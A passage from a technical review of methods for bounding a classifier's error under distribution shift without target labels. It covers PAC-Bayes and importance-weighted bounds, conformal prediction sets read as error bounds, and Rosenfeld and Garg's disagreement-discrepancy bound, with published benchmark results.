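Breitholtz and Johansson trained three networks on each task: LeNet-5 (a small image network), a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50. They repeated most experiments with five random seeds. All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks without data-dependent priors, but some fell below 1 when these priors were used.

The paper shows the values only in plots. For LeNet-5 on digits, the plot of the best bounds runs up to 5 without data-dependent priors and up to 1.75 with them. One plot for ResNet50 on X-rays, from a single seed, shows the true target error and the lowest bound on a scale that ends at 0.5, the error rate of guessing. Its caption does not name the bound, which may be the one that uses target labels. The paper doesn't give the share of X-rays without a finding, so the bounds can't be compared with the error of always predicting the most common class.

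The additive bound was the tightest overall on both tasks, and the importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight. But the additive bound is tight partly because it uses target labels. If the posterior is narrow, two networks drawn from it rarely disagree, so the joint error is nearly the same as the error. The change in joint error is then nearly the difference between target and source error, which is what a developer without labels wants to know. Of the bounds that need no target labels, the importance-weighted one was the tightest.

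The multiplicative bound was generally looser than either. It multiplies the joint error on the whole source by 11, so it is vacuous once two random networks are both wrong on one source case in eleven, even if most of those cases never occur in the target. Early in training, the MMD bound consisted mostly of the distance between the two sets of pixels, which further training on the same images cannot reduce. Breitholtz and Johansson did not adjust this distance for sampling variance, so their MMD values may be lower than the theorem requires.

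The bounds may be loose partly because the search for γ was coarse. For the importance-weighted and MMD bounds, Breitholtz and Johansson tried seven values, the highest three being 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. If the weighted error is 20% and β · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / *m* is 0.004, the bound is about 41% with γ = 0.5 and 40% with γ = 0.99, but the untried value γ = 0.9 would give about 24%. They mention a finer search as a possible improvement that they did not try.

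Another simplification makes the plotted values too low, at least on a strict reading. The bound covers the average over all networks in the posterior, but Breitholtz and Johansson estimated that average from five pairs of networks. The procedure they describe includes no margin for sampling error. A Hoeffding margin for ten independent draws would be 48 points at δ = 0.01. The real sampling error is probably far smaller, since networks from a narrow posterior make similar mistakes, but a certificate must hold without assuming this.

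The bounds were of limited use for choosing between networks. Stopping training when a bound was lowest did not generally give the lowest target error, because the KL divergence keeps growing while the network is still improving. The bounds tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, but Breitholtz and Johansson call this evidence inconclusive.

### What made the test favourable

Overlap held because the researchers mixed the collections themselves. Many standard benchmarks violate it. Breitholtz and Johansson give the example of training on photographed house numbers and testing on handwritten digits. Overlap does hold when the target is a subgroup of the source, such as the women among all patients with a condition.

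They also took the weights as known and computed them from the mixing proportions, which a hospital does not have. Breitholtz and Johansson warn that estimating the weights exactly may be infeasible for high-dimensional inputs and that a small error in them can change the bound considerably.

Both tasks had two classes, and most experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels, far less detail than a radiologist sees. Larger images reduced ResNet50's target error on X-rays but did not consistently reduce the lowest bound.

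Finally, the guarantee covers a network drawn at random from the posterior, while a hospital would normally use one fixed network. A majority vote over the posterior is wrong only when at least half of the networks are wrong, so its error is at most twice the average, and a bound of 30% becomes one of 60%. Sicilia and colleagues instead assume that the network at the posterior's centre errs about as often as the average one. Checking this assumption requires target labels. They had those labels, and found that the difference between the two error rates on source plus the difference on target rarely exceeded 4 points.

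### Estimating the weights with a domain classifier

The usual way to estimate importance weights is to train a second classifier, called a *domain classifier*, to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are equally large and the domain classifier gives an input probability *q* of coming from the target, the input's estimated weight is *q*/(1 − *q*). *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends this approach because predicting a single yes-or-no variable is much easier than modelling the distribution of high-dimensional data.

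The formula is very sensitive when *q* is near 1. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. A domain classifier that separates the two populations well therefore produces a few enormous weights, and these few cases dominate the weighted error. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

The effective sample size equals the number of cases if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single case has nearly all the weight. It is 22,424 for the X-ray source, or 9% of the 246,072 images, and about 34% of the sample for the digit source, although the largest weight is 11 in both tasks.

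Small differences in many features add up. In the table, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the target mean of each is 0.2 standard deviations above its source mean. When the weights are exactly right, the effective number of source cases is the actual number, here 100,000, divided by the mean squared weight. AUROC is the probability that the best possible domain classifier scores a random target case above a random source case.

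| Features | AUROC of the domain classifier | Effective number of source cases |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 | 36,800 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1,830 |
| 225 | 0.98 | 12 |

Overlap holds in every row, since any value can occur in both populations. But the weights have no upper limit, so β and the importance-weighted bound are infinite even with a single feature.

A synthetic test in *Mandoline* (2021) shows how an irrelevant feature can cause the same collapse. The task is to estimate the average of an outcome in the target. One relevant feature is 0 for 25% of source cases and 75% of target cases. A second, spurious feature is 1 for every target case but only a small share *p* of the 10,000 source cases. If *p* is one in a thousand, about ten source cases share the target's value of the spurious feature. Their true weights are 3,000 or 333, depending on the relevant feature, and the effective sample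 size is about 4. For small *p*, the weighted estimate was worse than the unweighted source average.

Without the spurious feature, each weight would be either 3 or 1/3, and the effective sample size would be about 4,300. A developer might similarly drop a new hospital's stain, but covariate shift must then hold for the remaining features.

### Estimated weights on natural shifts

Effective sample size can be high even when weighting has failed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested importance weighting for recalibrating language models that grade text, which means adjusting their stated confidence to match how often they are right. On natural shifts between kinds of text, the domain classifier reached a median AUROC of 1.0. But after clipping, which caps extreme weights, the weights were almost uniform, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. Every source text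 probably looked equally unlike the target, so all the weights ended up at the same limit and weighting had no effect.

On a constructed shift used to check the implementation, estimated weights reduced the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.324 to 0.256, nearly as much as the true weights did. The paper therefore attributes the failure on natural text to a lack of overlap in the chosen representation. A correction for label shift made the natural cases worse on average. A bound computed from these uniform weights would be the source error plus a margin, with no adjustment for the shift.

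In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), the estimated weights also varied greatly across ten runs that differed only in the algorithm's random choices. When the shift was from MNIST to photographed house numbers, most weights were close to 0, so a poor estimate for the few relevant images was enough to spoil the result. When the shift was from MNIST to another set of handwritten digits, the errors seemed to average out over many images.

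More labelled source data does not fix this problem. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) divides the gap between target error and weighted source error into sampling error, which shrinks as the source sample grows, and error from the weights, which is at most the average absolute difference between the estimated and true weights. If that average is 0.1, the bound needs another 10 points to be safe, but the developer doesn't know the average.

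Enabe and Provasi combined a PAC-Bayes bound on the weighted error with a network trained to estimate the weights, and tested it on tabular data with natural shifts. They report a single coverage failure for the version of the bound that holds at one fixed sample size. Because coverage on each data split varied with the size of the label shift, they attribute the failure to the covariate shift assumption rather than the bound itself. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but for a developer without target labels, the failure still counts as a violation of the bound.

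### What a certificate has to assume about the weights

Covariate shift, overlap and a known limit on the weights are still not enough for a useful bound from finite samples. Suppose that the classifier is wrong on half of the source inputs, and that these are scattered so finely among the rest that no sample reveals a pattern. The target might contain only inputs that the classifier gets right, or only inputs that it gets wrong. Both targets satisfy covariate shift and overlap, and no weight exceeds 2. The target error is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, but if inputs are continuous, no target input coincides with a labelled source input, so the samples look the same in both cases. A certificate with estimated weights must therefore also restrict how the weights can vary from one input to the next.

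*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) does this by assuming that the true weights belong to a family of functions of limited complexity. It learns the weights after clipping them at a chosen value *B* and bounds the error of the result for a finite sample. Clipping makes estimation more stable but lowers the weighted error, so an upper bound has to add back the lost weight, which is 1 minus the average clipped weight. In the example with weights of 3,000 and 333 on one source case in a thousand, clipping at 11 leaves an average weight of 0.011. The correction is then 0.989, which makes the bound nearly vacuous even if the classifier makes no errors on the source sample.

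Other recent theory leaves some of these problems open. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for known, bounded weights and defers a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights to future work. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) gives finite-sample results for training a better predictor on the target, but not for certifying the error of an existing one.

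Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, measured how much a certificate loses when the weights have to be estimated. Their certificate guarantees that a classifier that may decline to answer will answer at least a given share of target cases, and that at most a given share of those answers will be wrong. If the data cannot support both guarantees, the procedure issues no certificate. To make estimation possible, they assume that the shift follows a fixed division of the inputs into cells.

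In 1,024 synthetic settings, the procedure certified 583 with known weights and 8 with estimated weights, with no violations in either case. A plug-in method without such a guarantee violated the promises by a statistically significant amount in 662 settings. On a natural shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the procedure did not certify the model. Liu and colleagues later attributed this to the model, which by their estimate could not answer the required share of questions within the permitted error rate.

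## Conformal prediction sets read as error bounds

*Conformal prediction* uses a classifier's probabilities to produce a set of labels for each case, which can include labels that were nearly as likely as the top prediction. The sets are built to contain the true label at a rate chosen in advance. Counting the sets that hold more than one label requires no true labels, and under the right assumption that count gives a bound on the classifier's error.

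### Split conformal prediction

The usual version is *split conformal prediction*, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe in these steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled source cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label.
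3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.10, this is the 901st smallest.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores, so it is among the lowest 901 with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor classifier needs larger sets to get the same set coverage.

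The guarantee is an average over cases, so it does not ensure the same coverage for every class. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) built prediction sets for classifying seven skin conditions, and the sets met the coverage target overall. They contained the true label more often than the target rate for ordinary moles but less often for melanoma.

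The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. With 1,000 calibration cases, set coverage has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across samples. Using roughly the 922nd smallest score as the threshold, instead of the 901st, keeps set coverage at or above 90% for 99% of calibration samples. An error bound with a failure probability δ needs this stricter guarantee.

### From label sets to an error bound

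If the set contains only the label that the classifier predicts, the classifier is wrong exactly when the set misses the truth. Every error therefore occurs either on a case whose set misses the true label or on a case whose set is something other than the single predicted label. So

target error ≤ α + (share of target cases whose set is not exactly the predicted label)

as long as set coverage on the target is at least 1 − α. If α = 0.10 and 35% of target cases have such sets, the bound is 45%. The share comes from a sample, so it needs a margin of its own, which is 1.5 points for 10,000 target cases and δ = 0.01.

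An empty set never contains the true label, so α already accounts for it, and we add only the fraction of sets with two or more labels to α. If 5 of the 35 points are empty sets, the bound drops to 40%.

This inequality follows easily from the coverage guarantee, but it apparently hasn't been published as an error bound. The closest published result, in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), covers two-class tasks without shift, where the classifier answers only when the set holds one label. The error rate among those answers is α minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of one-label sets. With α = 0.10, no empty sets and 65% one-label sets, it is 15.4%. In *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, Flechsig and Pilz (2025) instead derive coverage from accuracy. They prove that if the classifier's accuracy is known to be 1 − β, sets calibrated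 without labels have a coverage of at least 1 − α − β. Using this result at a new hospital would require already knowing the classifier's accuracy there, which is the quantity to be bounded.

The bound becomes vacuous when the sets are large. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% set coverage with two classes. In the first, 80% of cases get a single correct label, 10% get a single wrong label and 10% get both labels, which gives an error bound of 20%. In the second, 90% get both labels and 10% get a single wrong label, which gives a bound of 100%. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds sets so that more of them hold exactly one label at a given coverage, which would tighten the bound, but the method also relies on exchangeability.

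The more serious problem is that α may not match the miss rate on the target. Suppose a developer sets α to 0.034, the source error of the tumour classifier described earlier. With two classes, the threshold then falls at about 0.5, and nearly every patch from every hospital gets exactly one label. The bound is 3.4% at any new hospital, but the true error at both held-out hospitals was above 20%. A smaller α would put both labels into some sets and raise the bound, but the developer would still be assuming that the miss rate at the new hospital is α.

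### Repairing coverage with importance weights

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee when the importance weights are known. When the method picks the threshold, it counts each calibration score in proportion to its input's weight. It also includes the new case's weight, with an infinite score because the true score is unknown. If the new case has more than a fraction α of the total weight, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights average 1 and α = 0.10, this happens to any input with a weight above about 111.

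Estimating the weights can reduce coverage. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) proves that set coverage is at least 1 − α minus half the average absolute error of the weights, once the estimated weights are scaled to average 1. An average error of 0.2 can reduce 90% coverage to 80%, so an error bound would have to add 10 percentage points. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* separates the coverage loss by source. A developer can estimate the loss from clipping and limited data and correct for it by requesting slightly higher coverage, but cannot estimate the loss that arises because the true weights lie outside the assumed family of functions.

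*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Dobriban and colleagues, 2021) proves the stricter version of the guarantee, which holds with high probability over the calibration sample, for weights below a known limit. Its sets met the required level on shifts constructed from DomainNet, while ordinary sets and weighted sets not corrected for the stricter guarantee missed it. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that when the covariate shift is completely unknown, with no restriction on the weights, sets that satisfy the stricter guarantee are uninformative.

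Weights can also make coverage worse if covariate shift is the wrong assumption. Han and colleagues simulated a pure label shift with 60 classes. Plain sets contained the true label for 88.7% of cases in the worst class, and weights based on the inputs alone lowered this to 79.9%.

*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) fits a threshold that varies with the input, and adds a penalty that pulls this threshold function towards the true weights. The penalty requires only averages over unlabelled source and target data, so the method avoids estimating a weight for each image. Joshi and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods on RxRx1, a WILDS collection of cell images from different laboratory batches. The guarantee still assumes covariate shift and a family of functions rich enough to represent the weights.

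### Set coverage and set size on natural shifts

*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest set of measurements. It compares plain conformal sets calibrated on source data with two methods that adapt to unlabelled target data.

ECP enlarges the sets when the classifier is unsure about the target. It computes the entropy of the classifier's probabilities for each target case, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. It then multiplies all probabilities by the 90th percentile of these entropies, or by its square, before applying the source threshold. EACP does the same and also retrains the network on the target inputs to make its predictions more certain. An error bound based on EACP would therefore apply to the retrained network, not the original.

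The table gives set coverage and mean set size for a target of 90%, using the squared version of both methods.

| Target data | Plain sets | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (re-collected photographs) | 81%, 2.5 labels | 91%, 7.6 | 91%, 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 50%, 3.4 | 72%, 23.3 | 80%, 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a network misclassified them) | 3%, 3.4 | 27%, 15.1 | 30%, 10.1 |
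| iWildCam (animals at new camera locations) | 84%, 3.9 | 88%, 5.5 | 89%, 5.6 |
| RxRx1 (cells from new batches) | 84%, 81.8 | 90%, 137 | 93%, 177 |
| FMoW (later satellite images) | 87%, 6.2 | 96%, 15.3 | 94%, 16.4 |

Plain sets fell short on all six targets, and their size gave little warning. They averaged 3.4 labels on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but missed the true label half the time on one and nearly always on the other. Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern on artificially distorted images, where plain sets stayed about the same size however much coverage they lost. This is especially bad for an error bound, because a developer can measure set size, which hardly changes, but has to assume the miss rate, which grows.

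The error bound can hold even when coverage is lost, because it counts every case with several labels in the set as a possible error, and the classifier is often right on those cases. On ImageNet-A, though, the sets missed 97% of true labels, and the classifier was wrong on each of those cases unless the set was empty. If few sets were empty, at least 87% of the sets had to contain several labels for the bound to hold.

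The mean set size does not determine that share. RxRx1 has 1,139 classes, so an average of 81.8 labels could mean that 7% of the sets contain every label and the rest contain one, or that every set contains about 80. The error bound would be about 17% in the first case and vacuous in the second.

The adapted methods got much closer to 90% coverage, but neither guarantees it. How much to enlarge the sets depends on the target labels. The squared version enlarged them by about the right amount for ImageNet-V2, too little for ImageNet-R and too much for FMoW, where the sets contained about 15 of 62 categories. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the same problem. It guarantees coverage for every target within a chosen distance of the source, and on iWildCam 90% coverage required sets of about 7 of the 182 classes. But the two numbers that define the distance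 came from a plot of coverage on the target, which requires target labels.

Some natural shifts do little harm. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that set coverage held on two WILDS text collections (toxic comments and product reviews) and two tabular data sets. The paper's warning sign, based on how heavily a model relies on a few features, raised no alarm on any of the four. In a larger group of tasks, coverage held on eight, and the warning sign raised no alarm on seven of them. These figures measure false alarms, but a developer relying on a bound mainly needs to know how often a warning sign misses a real failure.

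Results on medical images are less favourable. Mehrtens and colleagues trained tumour classifiers on three of the Camelyon17 hospitals and calibrated them on 1,000 patches. Without shift, accuracy was 97.6% and the prediction sets met their coverage targets, but the sets missed those targets at the other two hospitals. Changing only the proportion of tumour patches also broke the coverage guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled patches from the new hospitals restored it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) also uses labelled target cases to restore coverage, so neither remedy is label-free.

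*Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) found that prediction sets were larger at an outside hospital than on the internal test set, but they did not grow enough to offset the shift, and coverage fell short by much more.

### What unlabelled target data show about coverage

A developer can sometimes tell without labels that coverage has failed. Every empty set is a miss, so if more than a share α of the target sets are empty, set coverage is below 1 − α. In one experiment, Han and colleagues switched a classifier of human movements from one motion sensor to another. The sets held 0.72 labels on average, so at least 28% were empty, more than the allowed miss rate of 10%. Set coverage, measured with the true labels, was 50%.

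Coverage can fail even when no prediction set is empty. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) derive an upper bound on the change in coverage, averaged over all values of α, that needs no target labels. It relies on the fact that the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores the classifier gives to any label. They say the bound may be loose, and they use it mainly to reweight the calibration cases.

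At one fixed threshold, the same reasoning can never give a useful error bound. The scores guarantee only that set coverage is at least the share of sets containing every label, so the miss rate is at most 1 minus that share. The error bound then adds the share of sets with several labels. These include all the sets with every label, so the total is at least 1.

A useful bound therefore requires an assumption linking source to target. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) assume in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that the inputs within each class move by a limited amount. They calibrate on target cases, using the classifier's predictions in place of labels, and prove a lower bound on coverage that falls as the source loss and the distance moved increase. On digits and small photographs, the method recovered some of the lost coverage with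 larger prediction sets. Measuring how far each class moved would require target labels, so the distance must be assumed.

Han and colleagues calculate how much larger prediction sets must be without any such link. They require sets that contain the true label at rate 1 − α within every class, and place no restriction on how the target labels relate to the inputs. Their proof compares two possible targets with identical inputs. In the first target, every case in a region *A* belongs to a certain class, while in the second, none does. Outside *A*, the class is equally common in both. A method without target labels returns the same sets for both targets, so it must include the class in *A* often enough to reach the required coverage in the first, which adds unnecessary labels to the sets in the second.

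The minimum average number of extra labels per case is *m*(θ − α)/θ, where *m* is the share of cases in *A* and θ is the share of the class that lies in *A* in the first target. In an invented example, 30% of patches have an unfamiliar stain, and tumours with a familiar stain make up another 10% of all patches, so θ = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. With α = 0.10, the sets must contain an average of at least 0.26 extra labels per patch if the unfamiliar patches contain no tumours. The proof does not apply if covariate shift, label shift or another link between source and target holds.

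Han and colleagues also measured coverage for each class on real shifts. Each table cell gives the figure for a single threshold shared by all classes, followed by the figure for a separate source threshold for each class.

| Shift | Classes | Set coverage | Coverage of worst class | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements, new people | 60 | 88%, 88% | 70%, 77% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| Movements, new camera view | 60 | 92%, 93% | 80%, 88% | 4.2, 5.2 |
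| Movements, new sensor | 5 | 50%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 with added noise | 100 | 84%, 82% | 39%, 67% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98%, 97% | 19%, 86% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97%, 95% | 46%, 62% | 4.9, 13.9 |

Coverage was above 90% on the last two shifts, probably because photographs are easier to classify than clip art or sketches. On Office-Home, a single threshold gave 98% coverage overall but 19% for the worst class. The error bound uses only the overall figure, so it doesn't show when coverage is low for one class.

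Separate thresholds helped the worst class on five of the six shifts, but on DomainNet they nearly tripled the size of the sets and lowered the average coverage of the weakest tenth of classes. Han and colleagues say that the outcome cannot be predicted from the source thresholds alone. Labelled target cases make it possible to guarantee coverage in every class, but with 60 classes, useful sets require at least 74 of these cases per class.

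### Conformal output next to true accuracy

None of these studies reports the bound, α plus the share of sets with several labels, alongside the target error, so nobody appears to have measured how often it is violated or how tight it is. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) came closest in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, where they turned conformal sets into an estimate of accuracy and compared it with the true accuracy, mostly on medical images. For each target case they averaged the probabilities of the labels in its set, then averaged the results over all cases. They tried two rules for choosing the conformal level, each with and without first recalibrating the network's probabilities.

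The table shows the smallest and largest average error of these four versions for one network.

| Shift | True target accuracy | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 85% | 4.2 to 11.8 points |
| Skin images, second atlas | 51% | 0.8 to 17.3 points |
| Mammograms, outside hospital | 52% | 11.7 to 26.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, re-collected version | 71% | 8.6 to 19.9 points |

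No version was best on every shift, and choosing between them for a new hospital would require target labels. Lu and colleagues also note that the methods they compared tended to overestimate accuracy, so the implied error would be lower than the true error. The derived bound could be tested on the same data without new labels by counting the prediction sets with several labels and comparing the total with the known accuracy.

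## The disagreement bound and its results on eleven image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg compared their bound with the true error on about thirty shifts, using several kinds of trained network. In their method, Dis², the developer trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the deployed classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. If the critic still disagrees with the deployed classifier on only a small share of the target data, the bound is low. The method uses no importance weights or prediction sets.

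### From an identity to a bound

A classifier's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels. For any two ways of labelling inputs, *h* and *g*, the *disagreement discrepancy* is

Δ(*h*, *g*) = (share of target inputs on which *h* and *g* disagree) − (share of source inputs on which they disagree)

If *g* is the true labelling, written *y*\*, these two shares are the target and source error of *h*. So

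target error of *h* = source error of *h* + Δ(*h*, *y*\*)

This holds for every classifier and every shift, but computing the last term requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore put a trained critic *c* in place of the truth and assume that

Δ(*h*, *y*\*) ≤ Δ(*h*, *c*)

In other words, if the critic's labels were the true ones, *h* would lose at least as much accuracy between source and target as it actually does. The target error is then at most the source error plus Δ(*h*, *c*), both of which a developer can measure on samples.

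The samples need a margin. With n_S labelled source cases and n_T unlabelled target cases, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption is true:

target error of *h* ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(*h*, *c*) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each target case adds either 0 or 1/n_T to the measured sum. A source case adds 1/n_S if *h* is wrong and the critic agrees with it, subtracts 1/n_S if *h* is right and the critic disagrees, and otherwise adds nothing. A source case's contribution therefore ranges from −1/n_S to 1/n_S, a width of 2/n_S. Hoeffding's inequality squares this width, which produces the factor of 4.

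Suppose *h* is wrong on 10% of 10,000 source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those cases and on 30% of 10,000 target cases. The discrepancy is 0.28 and the margin for δ = 0.01 is 0.034, so the bound is 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.034, or about 41%. With only 68 target cases, the size of the smallest test sets in the benchmark, the margin grows to about 0.19 and the bound to 57%. Even unlimited source data would only reduce that margin to 0.18.

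### What the assumption requires

Adding the source error to both sides of the assumption turns it into the bound, and Rosenfeld and Garg note that the two are equivalent apart from sampling error. Covariate shift is a different kind of assumption, because one can argue for or against it from how the data arose and then derive a bound from it. Here the theorem supplies only the margin for sampling error, and the rest of the guarantee depends on whether training finds a bad enough critic.

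There are two reasons to expect that it will. First, the developer trains the critic to have a large discrepancy with *h*, while the true labelling is fixed without regard to *h*. Second, the critics are linear functions of the features the network computes for each image. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that such functions can remain accurate under large shifts, so something close to the true labelling is probably among the available critics. If the true labelling is among them, the best critic must have a discrepancy at least as large. But finding the best critic is intractable, so the assumption has to be about the critic that training finds.

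Only shifts that raise the error test the assumption. A critic identical to *h* never disagrees with it, so its discrepancy is 0. As long as training finds a critic with a discrepancy of at least 0, the assumption holds for any shift that does not raise the error. The bound is then never below the source error, apart from sampling error.

Rosenfeld and Garg also assume that a single labelling rule gives the true labels in both populations. If the rule can differ between them, the bound must include the λ term from the distance bounds. Mishra and Liu (2025) show this in *ODD*, but then they also set λ to 0.

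### One classifier instead of a whole class

The distance bounds also compare disagreement rates, but they take the largest change over all pairs of classifiers in a class, while Dis² keeps one member of the pair fixed. Searching over all pairs can make a bound very loose. In the interval example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The rule that assigns label 1 from −1/2 to 3/2 is right everywhere, but the HΔH bound on its error was at least 100%.

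Suppose this rule is deployed and the critic can be any interval. To disagree with the deployed rule on every target input, the critic must assign label 1 from 3/2 to 2 and label 0 from 1 to 3/2. An interval that does this cannot also assign label 1 from −1/2 to 0, so it disagrees with the deployed rule on half of the source, and its discrepancy is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A critic that matches the deployed rule on the whole source can disagree on at most half of the target, which also gives 0.5. No interval gives a larger discrepancy. The Dis² bound is therefore 50%, which is far above the true error of 0% and equal to the error rate of random guessing between two labels, but still below 100%.

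The lower number is valid only if the assumption holds. If the target labels were reversed, the assumption would fail, because no interval fits the reversed labelling in both populations. The bound would still be 50%, but the true error would be 100%.

The bound is specific to one classifier, so it can also differ between classifiers trained on the same data. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate this with two linear classifiers, one with an error bound of about 50% and the other with a bound of 100%. The second has the higher bound because a simple alternative labelling would make it wrong on every target input, whereas it would take a contrived labelling to do this to the first.

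Fixing one classifier also reduces the sampling margin. The developer trains the critic on one part of the data and measures disagreement on another, so Hoeffding's inequality only has to cover a single pair of classifier and critic. With 60,000 inputs from each population and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 790 percentage points for the 2010 distance bound with a VC dimension of 10,000.

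### Training the critic

The computation has five steps:

1. Freeze the trained network. For each image, record either the *features*, which are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, or the *logits*, which are its raw scores for each class.
2. Record the class that *h* predicts for each source and target image. The critic learns from these predictions and never uses the true labels.
3. Train a linear critic on the features or logits, with one loss that rewards agreement with *h* on source images and another that rewards disagreement on target images.
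4. Repeat this with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
5. Measure the source error and both disagreement rates on held-out data, and add the margin.

Keeping the largest discrepancy in step 4 is the cautious choice, since it gives the highest of the candidate bounds.

The agreement loss is the usual one for training classifiers. Disagreement is harder to train for, because a rate of disagreement has no useful gradient and there are many ways to disagree when there are more than two classes. Let *s* be the critic's score for the class that *h* predicts, and let *r* be the average of its scores for the other classes. Rosenfeld and Garg use

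disagreement loss = ln(1 + exp(*s* − *r*)) / ln 2

If the critic still agrees with *h*, *s* is the highest score and cannot be below the average of the others, so the loss is at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least the rate of agreement, and reducing the loss pushes agreement down. The loss is also convex in the scores, which makes it easier to minimise.

A low loss guarantees that the critic disagrees with *h*, but the critic can also disagree when the loss is high. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to the class that *h* predicts and scores of 2 and −4 to two others. The critic already disagrees with *h*, but the loss is 3.1, so training keeps adjusting it on a case that needs no further change. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, minimising the combined loss can miss the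 largest discrepancy even with unlimited data.

The choice of loss has a large effect on the bound. On held-out data, critics trained with this loss reached an average discrepancy of 0.332, while critics trained with an older loss, the negative of the usual training loss, reached only 0.169. The older loss has no lower limit, so a critic can keep reducing the average by disagreeing more strongly on images where it already disagrees. Switching to the older loss would lower the bound by about 16 points on average without changing the classifier's error. As with the approximate distances, the bound would look tighter because the critics were poorly trained.

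The same comparison shows that the critics overfit heavily. Their average discrepancy was 0.833 on their training data and about 0.33 on held-out data. A linear critic could therefore achieve a discrepancy of at least about 0.33 on the populations themselves, and the maximum could be much higher. More unlabelled target images would reduce the sampling margin but might also produce critics that disagree more on new images, so the bound could move in either direction.

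### Results for the three versions

Rosenfeld and Garg ran the test on the eleven image data sets described earlier. They used DenseNet-121 for the satellite and tumour images, ResNet-18 for CIFAR and BREEDS, and ResNet-50 for the other three. Some networks trained on labelled source images only. Others also used unlabelled target images, either by learning from their own confident predictions on them (FixMatch) or by adjusting their internal normalisation to them (BN-adapt). Two further methods, called *domain-adversarial*, train the network to make source and target features look alike, which keeps the critic's discrepancy artificially low. Rosenfeld and Garg report these methods separately because the bound's assumption is less likely to hold for them.

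The table gives the published results for the networks without domain-adversarial training, with δ = 0.01.

| Version of the bound | Bound coverage | Mean absolute error | Average shortfall when violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points | none |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 14.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 75.6% | 8.9 points | 7.7 points |

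An earlier version of the paper by Rosenfeld and Garg has the same coverage figures but slightly different mean absolute errors for the two logit versions, 15.0 and 8.3 points. The differences do not affect any conclusion, but later work sometimes quotes figures close to the earlier ones.

The bound is lower when the critic uses logits instead of features, because the critic is then more restricted. Each logit is a linear function of the features, so any linear critic on the logits is also available on the features, but not the other way round. On VisDA, which has 12 classes, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 12 logits.

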